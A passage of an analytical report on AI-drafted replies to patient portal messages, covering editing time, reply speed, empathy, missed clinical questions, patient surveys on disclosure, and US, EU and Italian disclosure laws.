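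On 300 real messages that paid experts had answered, drafts from a basic prompt contained 26% of what the expert had written, but only 7% of the draft matched anything in the expert's reply. Training on past conversations made the drafts less padded but also less complete. The share of the draft that matched the expert's reply rose to 15%, while the share of the expert's reply that the draft contained fell to 16%. Dartmouth announced that adapting the models improved their accuracy by 33%, which is a relative gain from a low starting point. On a combined score from 0 to 1, adaptation raised the result from 0.10 to 0.14 on the real messages and from 0.16 to 0.20 on partly invented ones.

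These scores probably overestimate how much editing the drafts would need, because a clinician may be happy to send a reply that she wouldn't have written. Two doctors can also write good but quite different replies to the same patient, as the Boston simulation with oncologists showed.

In one example, the difference between the model's draft and the physician's response is harder to attribute to personal preference. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

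Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, told Dartmouth that his colleagues estimated they saved about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that a draft would help substantially only if doctors had to edit less than 30% of it. Neither figure is based on timed measurements.

### Which edits take the time

Poursoltan and colleagues examined what physicians change in AI-generated messages and how long the edits take. According to Xi (2026), *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, edits to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time overall. Both kinds of edit mainly concern content. A model can write "we'd love to see you soon" without information about whether the clinic has a free slot, which someone then has to find.

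Better access to the chart might remove some of this work. The clinicians in the radiation oncology study by Cao and colleagues also estimated how much editing each draft would need, on a scale where four meant the most editing. Epic's drafts averaged 2.38, and those from the two systems that search the patient's records averaged 1.46 and 1.41. These were impressions, as nobody was timed editing the drafts. The systems with the lower estimates were also rated more empathetic, so reducing the editing a draft needs doesn't seem to require making it less empathetic.

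### Faster replies and slower replies at Columbia

Two news summaries from autumn 2026 apparently describe the same study, which covers 983,154 first replies from 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center between March 2023 and May 2025. The hospital introduced Epic's drafting tool in December 2024. The summaries seem to disagree about whether drafts speed up replies. Overton (2026) is headlined *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, while Yesil (2026), in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, warns of longer delays.

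The summaries emphasise different comparisons. Turnaround time rose by 8.6% overall after the tool was introduced, but it was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft. Both results can be true, and together they don't establish that the drafts made clinicians faster or slower.

Suppose that simple messages used to get a reply in seven hours and hard ones in ten, and that all replies then became 8.6% slower, perhaps because more patients were writing that winter. If clinicians used drafts only for the simple messages, drafted replies would go out 30% sooner than the others even if the drafts saved no time. Statistical adjustment might not remove all of this difference. Yesil attributes the overall slowdown to the software adding a supervision step without replacing old habits. This is also possible and fits the longer reading times in San Diego and Groningen.

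The tool did not change the share of replies that clinicians sent after hours by a statistically significant amount (the difference was 0.61 percentage points), but it may have shifted when they did some of the work. For questions about test results that arrived during the day, replies based on a draft were 3.67 points less likely to go out after hours, but for messages that arrived outside clinic hours, they were 4.52 points more likely to. Yesil suggests that having a draft makes it easier for a doctor to answer from home. These results depended on how the researchers defined working hours.

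An evening reply takes up a doctor's free time, but it could greatly help a patient whose calf began to hurt that afternoon if the doctor opens the chart before approving the draft. Turnaround time doesn't measure whether the doctor did this, so a dangerous reply counts as a success if it goes out quickly.

### Whether the warm sentences survive

None of these studies counted how many of a draft's kind sentences reached the patient, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Physicians in New York tended to choose drafts with less warmth, while the physician in San Diego enjoyed sending the warm ones. In Groningen, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft sent messages about as long as the draft (54 words against 53), so they weren't routinely cutting its pleasantries unless they replaced them with other text. Most of the clinicians' own replies in the Dartmouth study contained some empathy,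 which suggests that few clinicians object to kind sentences in themselves.

The effect of prompt changes on tone is just as unclear. After the New York hospital refined its prompts, drafts became more popular with its physicians, who preferred short, informative ones. The refinements may have made the drafts plainer, or they may only have improved the information. A hospital that keeps adjusting its prompt to increase physicians' use of drafts could gradually and unintentionally remove warmth that patients would have liked. At a clinic where support staff answer most messages, the same process could make drafts steadily warmer.

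Researchers already have the tools to find out what clinicians do with the sympathetic sentences in drafts. A hospital could run Seegmiller and colleagues' classifier on a few thousand pairs of drafts and sent replies, then count how often clinicians kept each type of sentence. It would be reassuring if they kept 90% of the sympathy and added questions the drafts had missed, but if they kept the sympathy and added nothing, they would seem much more likely to have approved the drafts at a glance.

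### Messages from people in distress

The San Diego pilot also shows what some patients receive when nobody uses a warm draft. Tai-Seale presents several messages about mental health as illustrations, not as a representative sample. One patient, whom Tai-Seale calls Caroline, wrote that her mother had attempted suicide the previous Friday. She asked about her mother's treatment, how to look after her father, and whether she herself should restart Lexapro, an antidepressant.

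The draft expressed sympathy about the patient's mother and answered the three questions in general terms. The clinic instead sent a template with a line hoping the message found her well, a request to call a nurse about "your symptoms", and the opening hours. Two days later a nurse wrote, "So sorry to hear about your mom!", gave her a crisis line, and explained how to find care outside California, where she was staying.

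The unused draft was kinder than the template and addressed what Caroline had written. But it had no crisis number, and it responded to her question about Lexapro by suggesting that she contact a mental health professional. The nurse's message was the best of the three because she had found out where Caroline was and what help was available there.

Another patient, Deborah, described severe anxiety and depression and said she developed "bad thoughts". Her therapist had suggested she consider medication. The system produced no draft. After a template about check-in times and copayments, a nurse asked whether she was having suicidal thoughts and whether she was in a safe place.

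Tai-Seale later used a newer model to draft a reply to Deborah. The draft included reassurance that her feelings were understandable, praise for talking to her therapist, and a recommendation to discuss medication with the therapist, who had already sent her to the doctor about it. It included no question about the bad thoughts. The nurse's reply was also sympathetic ("I am so sorry to hear this"), but she then asked about the bad thoughts, which was the most important question.

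The oldest draft in the set that agreed to a request was a risky reply to a patient who asked for more Percocet, an opioid painkiller. It promised to reorder the drug and named the pharmacy, but nobody sent it. The newer model's draft did not simply agree, and it surrounded a short lecture on responsible opioid use with phrases such as "I'm committed to your well-being". Both drafts were guesses at a decision that only the prescriber could make.

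### Replies that bring more messages

A long, warm reply could lead a patient to write back more often. Drafts commonly end by inviting further contact, and the one to Caroline asked her not to hesitate to get in touch. But a fuller answer could also leave a patient with less to ask about, and so lead to fewer messages. None of the deployment studies reports which happens. The Columbia researchers analysed first replies, so a second message from the same patient wouldn't have affected their assessment of the drafts.

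Even a small rise in follow-up messages would matter for workload. Based on the New York figures, 100 drafted replies save 2,400 seconds. Seven extra patient messages, at 331 seconds each, would use up nearly all of that time.

But more messages aren't necessarily a bad result. If the calf patient feels welcome to write again and mentions that her leg is now swollen, the extra message is useful. A hospital would need to look at what the follow-up messages contain. "Thanks, you're so kind!" takes a few seconds to read and gives the clinic no new information, while "Sorry, do I come in or not?" is a sign that the first reply didn't make clear what the patient should do.

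### Outcomes for patients

The deployment studies have measured one thing that patients would notice, the wait for a reply. The table lists other things they would notice, with the closest available evidence for each.

| Outcome | Measured in these deployments? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the reply arrives | Yes, at Columbia | Longer after the rollout, shorter for replies based on a draft |
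| Delayed care or other harm | No | Simulations in which physicians missed planted errors |
| Understanding of the advice | No | Repeated questions in a trial with outpatients |
| Complaints | No | Negative emotions in the same trial |
| Trust in the clinician | No | Survey experiments with invented messages |

*Large language models in real-world clinical workflows* describes a trial outside the portal, in which Wan and colleagues randomised 2,164 outpatients at two medical centres to nurses who worked alone or with a language model. Patients repeated their questions in 3.2% of cases with the model and 14.4% without it. Negative emotions appeared in 2.4% of cases with the model and 7.8% without it, and satisfaction was higher with the model.

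This is encouraging, because people often repeat a question when they haven't understood the answer. But these patients were dealing with reception nurses, who could clear up a misunderstanding on the spot, whereas a patient reading a portal message at home has to notice the misunderstanding herself. The trial also can't separate the effects of a kinder tone and a more complete answer, since the model improved both.

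Research on drafting may be getting closer to real patients. In *Replies Written With vs Without Generative AI Assistance*, Fiorella, MacMillen and colleagues (2026) examine perceived empathy and quality in real communication between patients and physicians, which avoids the weakness of using invented messages. Patient Care Online (2026) notes that the Dartmouth announcement did not report patient outcomes or adverse events.

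Delayed care is the most important gap in the evidence and the hardest to fill, because dangerous messages are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from someone with an undiagnosed clot. Even Columbia's 983,154 replies would then include only about 98 replies to such patients, about 22 of them in the six months after the tool arrived. If clinicians used a fifth of the drafts, roughly four of these patients would have received a reply based on one, which is too few to learn much from.

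Several health systems would have to pool their records or count a more common event, such as an emergency visit within a week of a message that led to no appointment. They could also hide the draft for a random half of messages. Clinicians would then no longer decide which messages had a draft, so a difference in emergency visits between the two halves would be much harder to attribute to anything other than the drafts.

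## Surveys, laws and professional rules on telling patients

Patients often can't tell whether a doctor's message began as a machine's draft. Most people say they would want to know when AI plays a part in their care. Several laws now require clinics to tell them, but the one that deals most directly with messages, a California law, doesn't apply if a licensed clinician has read the draft.

### What people say they want to know

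*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Of those surveyed, 72% thought it extremely or very important for providers to tell them about any use of AI in their care. Sixteen percent said a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure.

Pew asked about six uses of AI, but not about drafting messages. The closest were explaining lab results, where 80% thought the provider or office should tell them about it, and ordering refills, where 64% did. In November 2025, a survey described in the University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* asked a similar question, but let people choose between giving permission each time, being notified each time without giving permission, and neither.

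| Use of AI | Pew: providers should tell patients | Michigan: notify or ask permission | Michigan: ask permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (Michigan also included choosing treatments) | 81% | 86% | 54% |
| Taking notes (Michigan also included visit summaries) | 72% | 84% | 46% |
| Scheduling (Michigan also included billing) | 56% | 84% | 45% |

The surveys' results are similar for diagnosis but differ by 28 points for scheduling. Sampling error can't explain that gap, since the Michigan survey's margin of error was about three points, but the answer options might. Pew offered yes, no and "not sure", while two of Michigan's three options involved telling the patient, and someone with no strong view could easily have chosen the middle one.

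It's also hard to believe that 45% of Americans want a clinic to ask permission every time software books an appointment. Some who said so were probably expressing a general wish for more control. In the Pew survey, 63% wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care.

Other surveys found similar support for disclosure. In AARP's *Artificial intelligence usage by health care providers*, nine in ten older adults said patients should have the right to be informed. Censuswide's *The Invisible Algorithm* reports that 84% of British adults want providers to tell patients about AI in their diagnosis or treatment. Of those, 62%, or about half of all adults, always want to be told.

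In small group discussions reported in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, patients wanted AI-generated portal messages to be clearly distinguished from notes that a clinician had written. "I want to know upfront if this is summarizing or interpreting my results," one participant said. That request asks for more detail than an "AI" label gives, and it is harder to meet when a clinician has edited half of a draft.

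Not everyone wants to be told that AI is being used. In *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers*, a British study of AI in medication reviews, some participants said an explanation from their GP would win their trust. Others saw no need for one because they trusted the National Health Service to have tested its tools.

### Wanting to know and liking the message less

These answers are compatible with the Duke experiment, in which an AI label slightly lowered satisfaction, because people often want information that will please them less. Someone buying a used car, for example, wants to know if it has been in an accident, even though they will like the car less if it has.

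A lower rating can be a reason to disclose, because it suggests readers use the information. Michelle Mello and two Stanford colleagues make a related legal argument in JAMA, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025). American consent law requires doctors to disclose what would be material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept care. In surveys they cite, 60% of adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified.

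The law professor Sara Gerke says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that consent doctrine doesn't necessarily require clinicians to disclose their use of AI in most cases, and that there is little case law on the subject.

Cavalier and colleagues never asked people at Duke whether they wanted to be told, and inferred their preferences from satisfaction. Surveys ask directly, but respondents give up nothing by saying yes, and few will have imagined receiving 40 notices a year. A health system could learn more by letting patients choose in the portal whether to see notices. Cavalier and colleagues consider individual choice ethically reasonable but difficult in practice. The results would also depend heavily on the default, because many people never change their settings.

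### California's notice and its exemption

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients. It applies only to communications about "patient clinical information", meaning information about a patient's health, and not to scheduling, billing or other clerical matters (AGORA, *California Assembly Bill 3030*, 2024).

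A message that the law covers must include a disclaimer that generative AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. In a letter, email or occasional message, the disclaimer has to appear prominently at the beginning. In an online chat it must stay on display throughout, and in a phone call the patient must hear it at the start and the end. An automatic reply to the patient with the sore calf could meet both requirements with an opening like this (the wording is invented):

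> Generative AI wrote this message. To speak to a nurse, call the clinic at 555-0100.

Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to an analysis by the Medical Board of California (2024). The exemption covers most of the drafting systems researchers have studied, because a clinician decides what to send. Stanford and UC San Diego, for example, could send patients reviewed drafts today without a notice.

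The law still applies to chatbots that answer clinical questions on their own and to drafts that only unlicensed staff have checked. Such drafts could become more common if clinics follow the New York health system in passing more messages to support staff. In California, a receptionist who approved a draft about a sore calf would have to include the notice.

The exemption's one advantage is that it gives clinics a reason to have every clinical message read by a qualified person who could lose her licence. But the law doesn't define "read and reviewed", or require the clinician to open the chart, spend a minimum amount of time or record what she checked. In Biro's simulation, most physicians missed each planted error, and the messages they sent would probably have qualified for the exemption. California lets clinics drop the warning because a clinician has checked the draft, but the evidence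 suggests that this check often fails.

A newer California law comes closer to addressing weak review of drafts. Assembly Bill 1979, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, requires clinics to take reasonable steps so that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when an AI system informs care. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), this includes systems that make recommendations about the timing of care. The law might well cover a draft that tells the calf patient to come in only if her leg swells. But a doctor can retain the ability to disagree with a draft without ever using that ability. Most California laws take effect the following January, so clinics probably have until 2027 to comply.

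(GovBuddy's summary could give the impression that AB 1979 introduces the disclaimer. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) lists that duty under existing law, and the new law leaves it unchanged.)

### Texas, the European Union and Italy

Texas has two laws on telling patients about AI, and neither exempts text that a clinician has reviewed. *S.B. No. 1188*, in effect since September 2025, covers AI used for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record. Practitioners who use AI this way must review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it.

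The other law, H.B. 149, took effect in January 2026 and is broader but vaguer. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a provider must give patients a disclosure if AI is "used in relation to" their care. But the provider must disclose that the patient "is interacting with" an AI system, which doesn't really describe reading a doctor's message. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as applying when the patient interacts with AI. TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law* describes it as applying when AI is used in treatment. AI drafts that a clinician reviews could be exempt under the Texas Medical Association's reading but probably not under TMLT's.

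Even on the broader reading, H.B. 149 doesn't require a label on each message. Except in an emergency, the provider has to give the disclosure by the date the service begins, and can do so with a link to a web page. The calf patient might have clicked past that link a year before her flight. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and can't if the provider fixes the problem within 60 days of a warning.

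In the European Union, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, regardless of a system's risk class (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). They cover, among other things, AI that interacts directly with people, AI that generates content, and AI-written text on matters of public interest (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*). A patient in Groningen who gets an AI-drafted reply that her clinician has reviewed probably has no right to a visible notice under Article 50, because she is arguably interacting with the clinician and a message about her leg isn't text on a matter of public interest.

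The article also requires developers to mark generated text in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply. Patients won't see the mark unless the portal displays it.

Individual countries can set stricter rules. Italy's Law 132/2025 requires clinicians to tell patients about any use of AI in their care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*.

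The table applies these rules to an automatic message that a refill is ready and to a doctor-reviewed reply about a scan that might show cancer. Courts have not yet settled most of these points, so several entries give only the more likely reading.

| Law | Automatic refill notice | Reviewed reply about a possible cancer |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | Probably no notice, as a clerical matter | No notice |
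| Texas, S.B. 1188 | No notice | Notice if AI used the record to suggest a diagnosis or treatment |
| Texas, H.B. 149 | Possibly a general disclosure at the start of care | Possibly the same general disclosure |
| EU, Article 50 | Unclear, because the patient isn't in a conversation | Probably no visible notice |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Notice if sending refills counts as care | Notice |

Twenty-two American states enacted another 33 health AI laws in 2026, out of more than 280 bills, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*. Disclaimers were a common theme. A health system with clinics in several states may find it simplest to follow the strictest rule everywhere.

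### Guidance for clinicians and a hospital's wording

Doctors may find little practical advice on telling patients about AI. *Clinicians Need More Clarity on Ethical Obligations with AI* (Kusterbeck, 2025) quotes the researcher Meghan Hurley as saying, "Clinicians are looking for more concrete and realistic guidance." Many of the new state laws on AI in clinical care and mental health address disclosure, according to an American Medical Association brief. But physicians who must tell patients still have to decide when to do so and what to say. TMLT points out that the Texas laws leave doctors to devise their own procedures.

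In Britain, *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, from an association of colorectal surgeons, recommends that surgeons get patients' consent before using generative AI in ways that affect patients' "self-determination and autonomy". A reply about a possible cancer might do so if its wording influences whether the patient agrees to a biopsy, but a refill notice hardly would.

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* suggests that correcting the grammar of text a clinician has approved may not need individual disclosure, while patient-specific output such as a risk estimate does. That distinction seems sensible, but a tool that makes messages kinder can also add patient-specific advice. When Llama rewrote urologists' replies at the Mayo Clinic, it sometimes added follow-up that no doctor had recommended.

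California's law doesn't apply to Duke, whose notice attributes the message to Dr. T. "with the support of automated tools". The notice would probably fail the California standard because it leaves out generative AI and instructions for reaching a person. One that met the standard would be more informative, but patients might like it less.

### Respect, noise and risk

Cavalier and colleagues argue that hospitals should tell patients the source of a message even if satisfaction falls a little. They write that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including who or what wrote the message. Clinicians already have more power than patients, and hiding the source would add to the imbalance.

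The argument for telling patients doesn't depend on their being able to act on the information. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 members of patient advisory councils at a large hospital network. On average, the members agreed that all patients should know how AI is used in their care (4.48 out of 5), but were nearly neutral about a right to opt out (3.33). The sample was small, nearly all white and mostly people with degrees, but the gap suggests that people can value knowing how AI is used even when they don't ask for a choice.

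It is hard to say where such a right would stop. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should get permission for each type of suture, or doctors on call should admit to looking something up. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that patients have strong claims over their bodies and their health information, but less clear claims over the tools a clinician thinks with. Drafted messages differ from sutures and looked-up references because the patient reads the model's sentences and takes them for her doctor's.

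The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby supports transparency in principle but doubts that notices achieve much. In Cavalier and colleagues' summary, she argues that a bare notice will mean little to patients, while an explanation of technical details, risks and benefits may overwhelm them. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* adds that patients rarely read or understand the forms they already get, and often can't refuse them without losing care. Its title refers to the danger that a hospital will treat telling patients as a substitute for making the tool safe. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London argue that safety, efficacy and equity have to come first.

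Mello, Char and Xu's framework in JAMA falls between these positions. Mello sets out its two tests in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. The first is the risk of physical harm, which depends on the tool, the likelihood that errors will reach patients, and how serious those errors could be. The second is whether telling patients gives them a meaningful opportunity to act, by opting out or by changing their behaviour in ways that help them. Under the framework, organisations should be open about using even those tools that need no notice at the point of care.

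Suppose the refill notice reads, "Your blood pressure tablets are ready at the pharmacy." Respect for the patient is a reason to tell her that AI wrote it, and many of the 64% in Pew's survey who wanted to know about AI ordering refills would want her told. But she can do very little with the information except check the label on the bottle, which she should do anyway. If every such message includes a disclosure, she may also learn to skip disclosures. Both of Mello's tests support a general statement on the portal instead, which would also largely address the concern about respect.

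The other message might read, "Your scan shows a small spot on your lung. Most spots like this are harmless, so we'll repeat the scan in six months." A mistake here could delay treatment for cancer. Knowing that a machine wrote the draft would also be useful to the patient, who could call to ask whether the doctor had looked at the scan. Both tests therefore favour telling her.

California's exemption rests on the assumption that errors are unlikely to reach the patient if a doctor has reviewed the message. Simulations of review suggest that this is optimistic. Nobody knows how often drafts in real clinics contain dangerous errors, so the risk could still be small, but review alone isn't a good enough reason to conclude that it is.

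Under Stein and colleagues' framework, a general written notice is enough for reliable tools with little risk of automation bias, but tools that are highly prone to it require informed consent. If physicians in clinics miss errors as often as those in Biro's experiment did, drafting software could require consent too. A clinic would then have to discuss risks and alternatives before using a draft to tell the patient with calf symptoms to come in today. That would be absurd if it delayed the reply.

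Blumenthal-Barby's objection still applies to the wording. "AI helped to write this message" leaves the patient with the spot on her lung unsure what to worry about. A more useful notice would be "Dr. T. looked at your scan and decided when to repeat it. AI helped to word this message." This is nearly as short as Duke's notice and answers the question she is most likely to have. Software shouldn't add it automatically, though, because it is true only if Dr. T. looked at the scan.

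### Whether "I'm so sorry" needs a stricter rule

The laws in the table don't treat sympathy differently from information. In California, one disclaimer covers both the result and the condolences in a chatbot's message about a patient's scan. Another California law, AB 489, in force since January 2026, bans AI from using titles or phrases that imply clinical authority, as Hooper Lundy's *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law* explains. It addresses false claims to a licence and doesn't cover pretended feelings.

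There is a reasonable case for treating advice and sympathy differently. "Take this with food" is good or bad advice whoever wrote it, and a pharmacist can check it, but whether "I'm so sorry" is true depends on the sender. Sympathy may also lose the most when patients learn that a machine wrote it, since in Rubin and colleagues' experiments the AI label mainly hurt replies that emphasised caring and shared feeling.

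But a separate notice for sympathy would be awkward. Few patients want to be told that AI wrote "I'm so sorry," and clinics would probably respond by removing the kind sentences. The notice also seems unnecessary when a clinician reads the draft and is willing to say those words as her own, as people do with a printed condolence card. If she isn't willing, she can delete them.

When a chatbot replies on its own, there is no clinician to adopt its statements of sympathy. It could avoid this problem by writing about the patient instead of itself. For example, "Waiting for a scan result is hard" can be true and kind whether or not anyone feels sympathy.

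Maine has gone further in mental health care, where emotional support is often part of the treatment. Its HB 2082, from April 2026, bars licensed mental health professionals from using AI to make therapeutic communications, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A therapist there may have to write her own reply to a patient in despair, even if she would have carefully reviewed an AI draft. The law protects patients from expressions of concern written by AI, but they may not get kinder or more useful replies, as the template that the San Diego clinic sent Caroline shows.

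Sentences about what the clinician has done or will do need more care than "I'm so sorry" because they make factual claims as well as sounding warm. A patient who reads "I've looked closely at your scan" in an AI-drafted message may decide against a second opinion, and one who reads "We'll keep a close eye on this" may wait for a call. The model usually lacks the information needed to verify that such statements will be true when the message is sent. A general AI notice wouldn't correct a false statement, so the clinician has to make sure each one is true or remove it.
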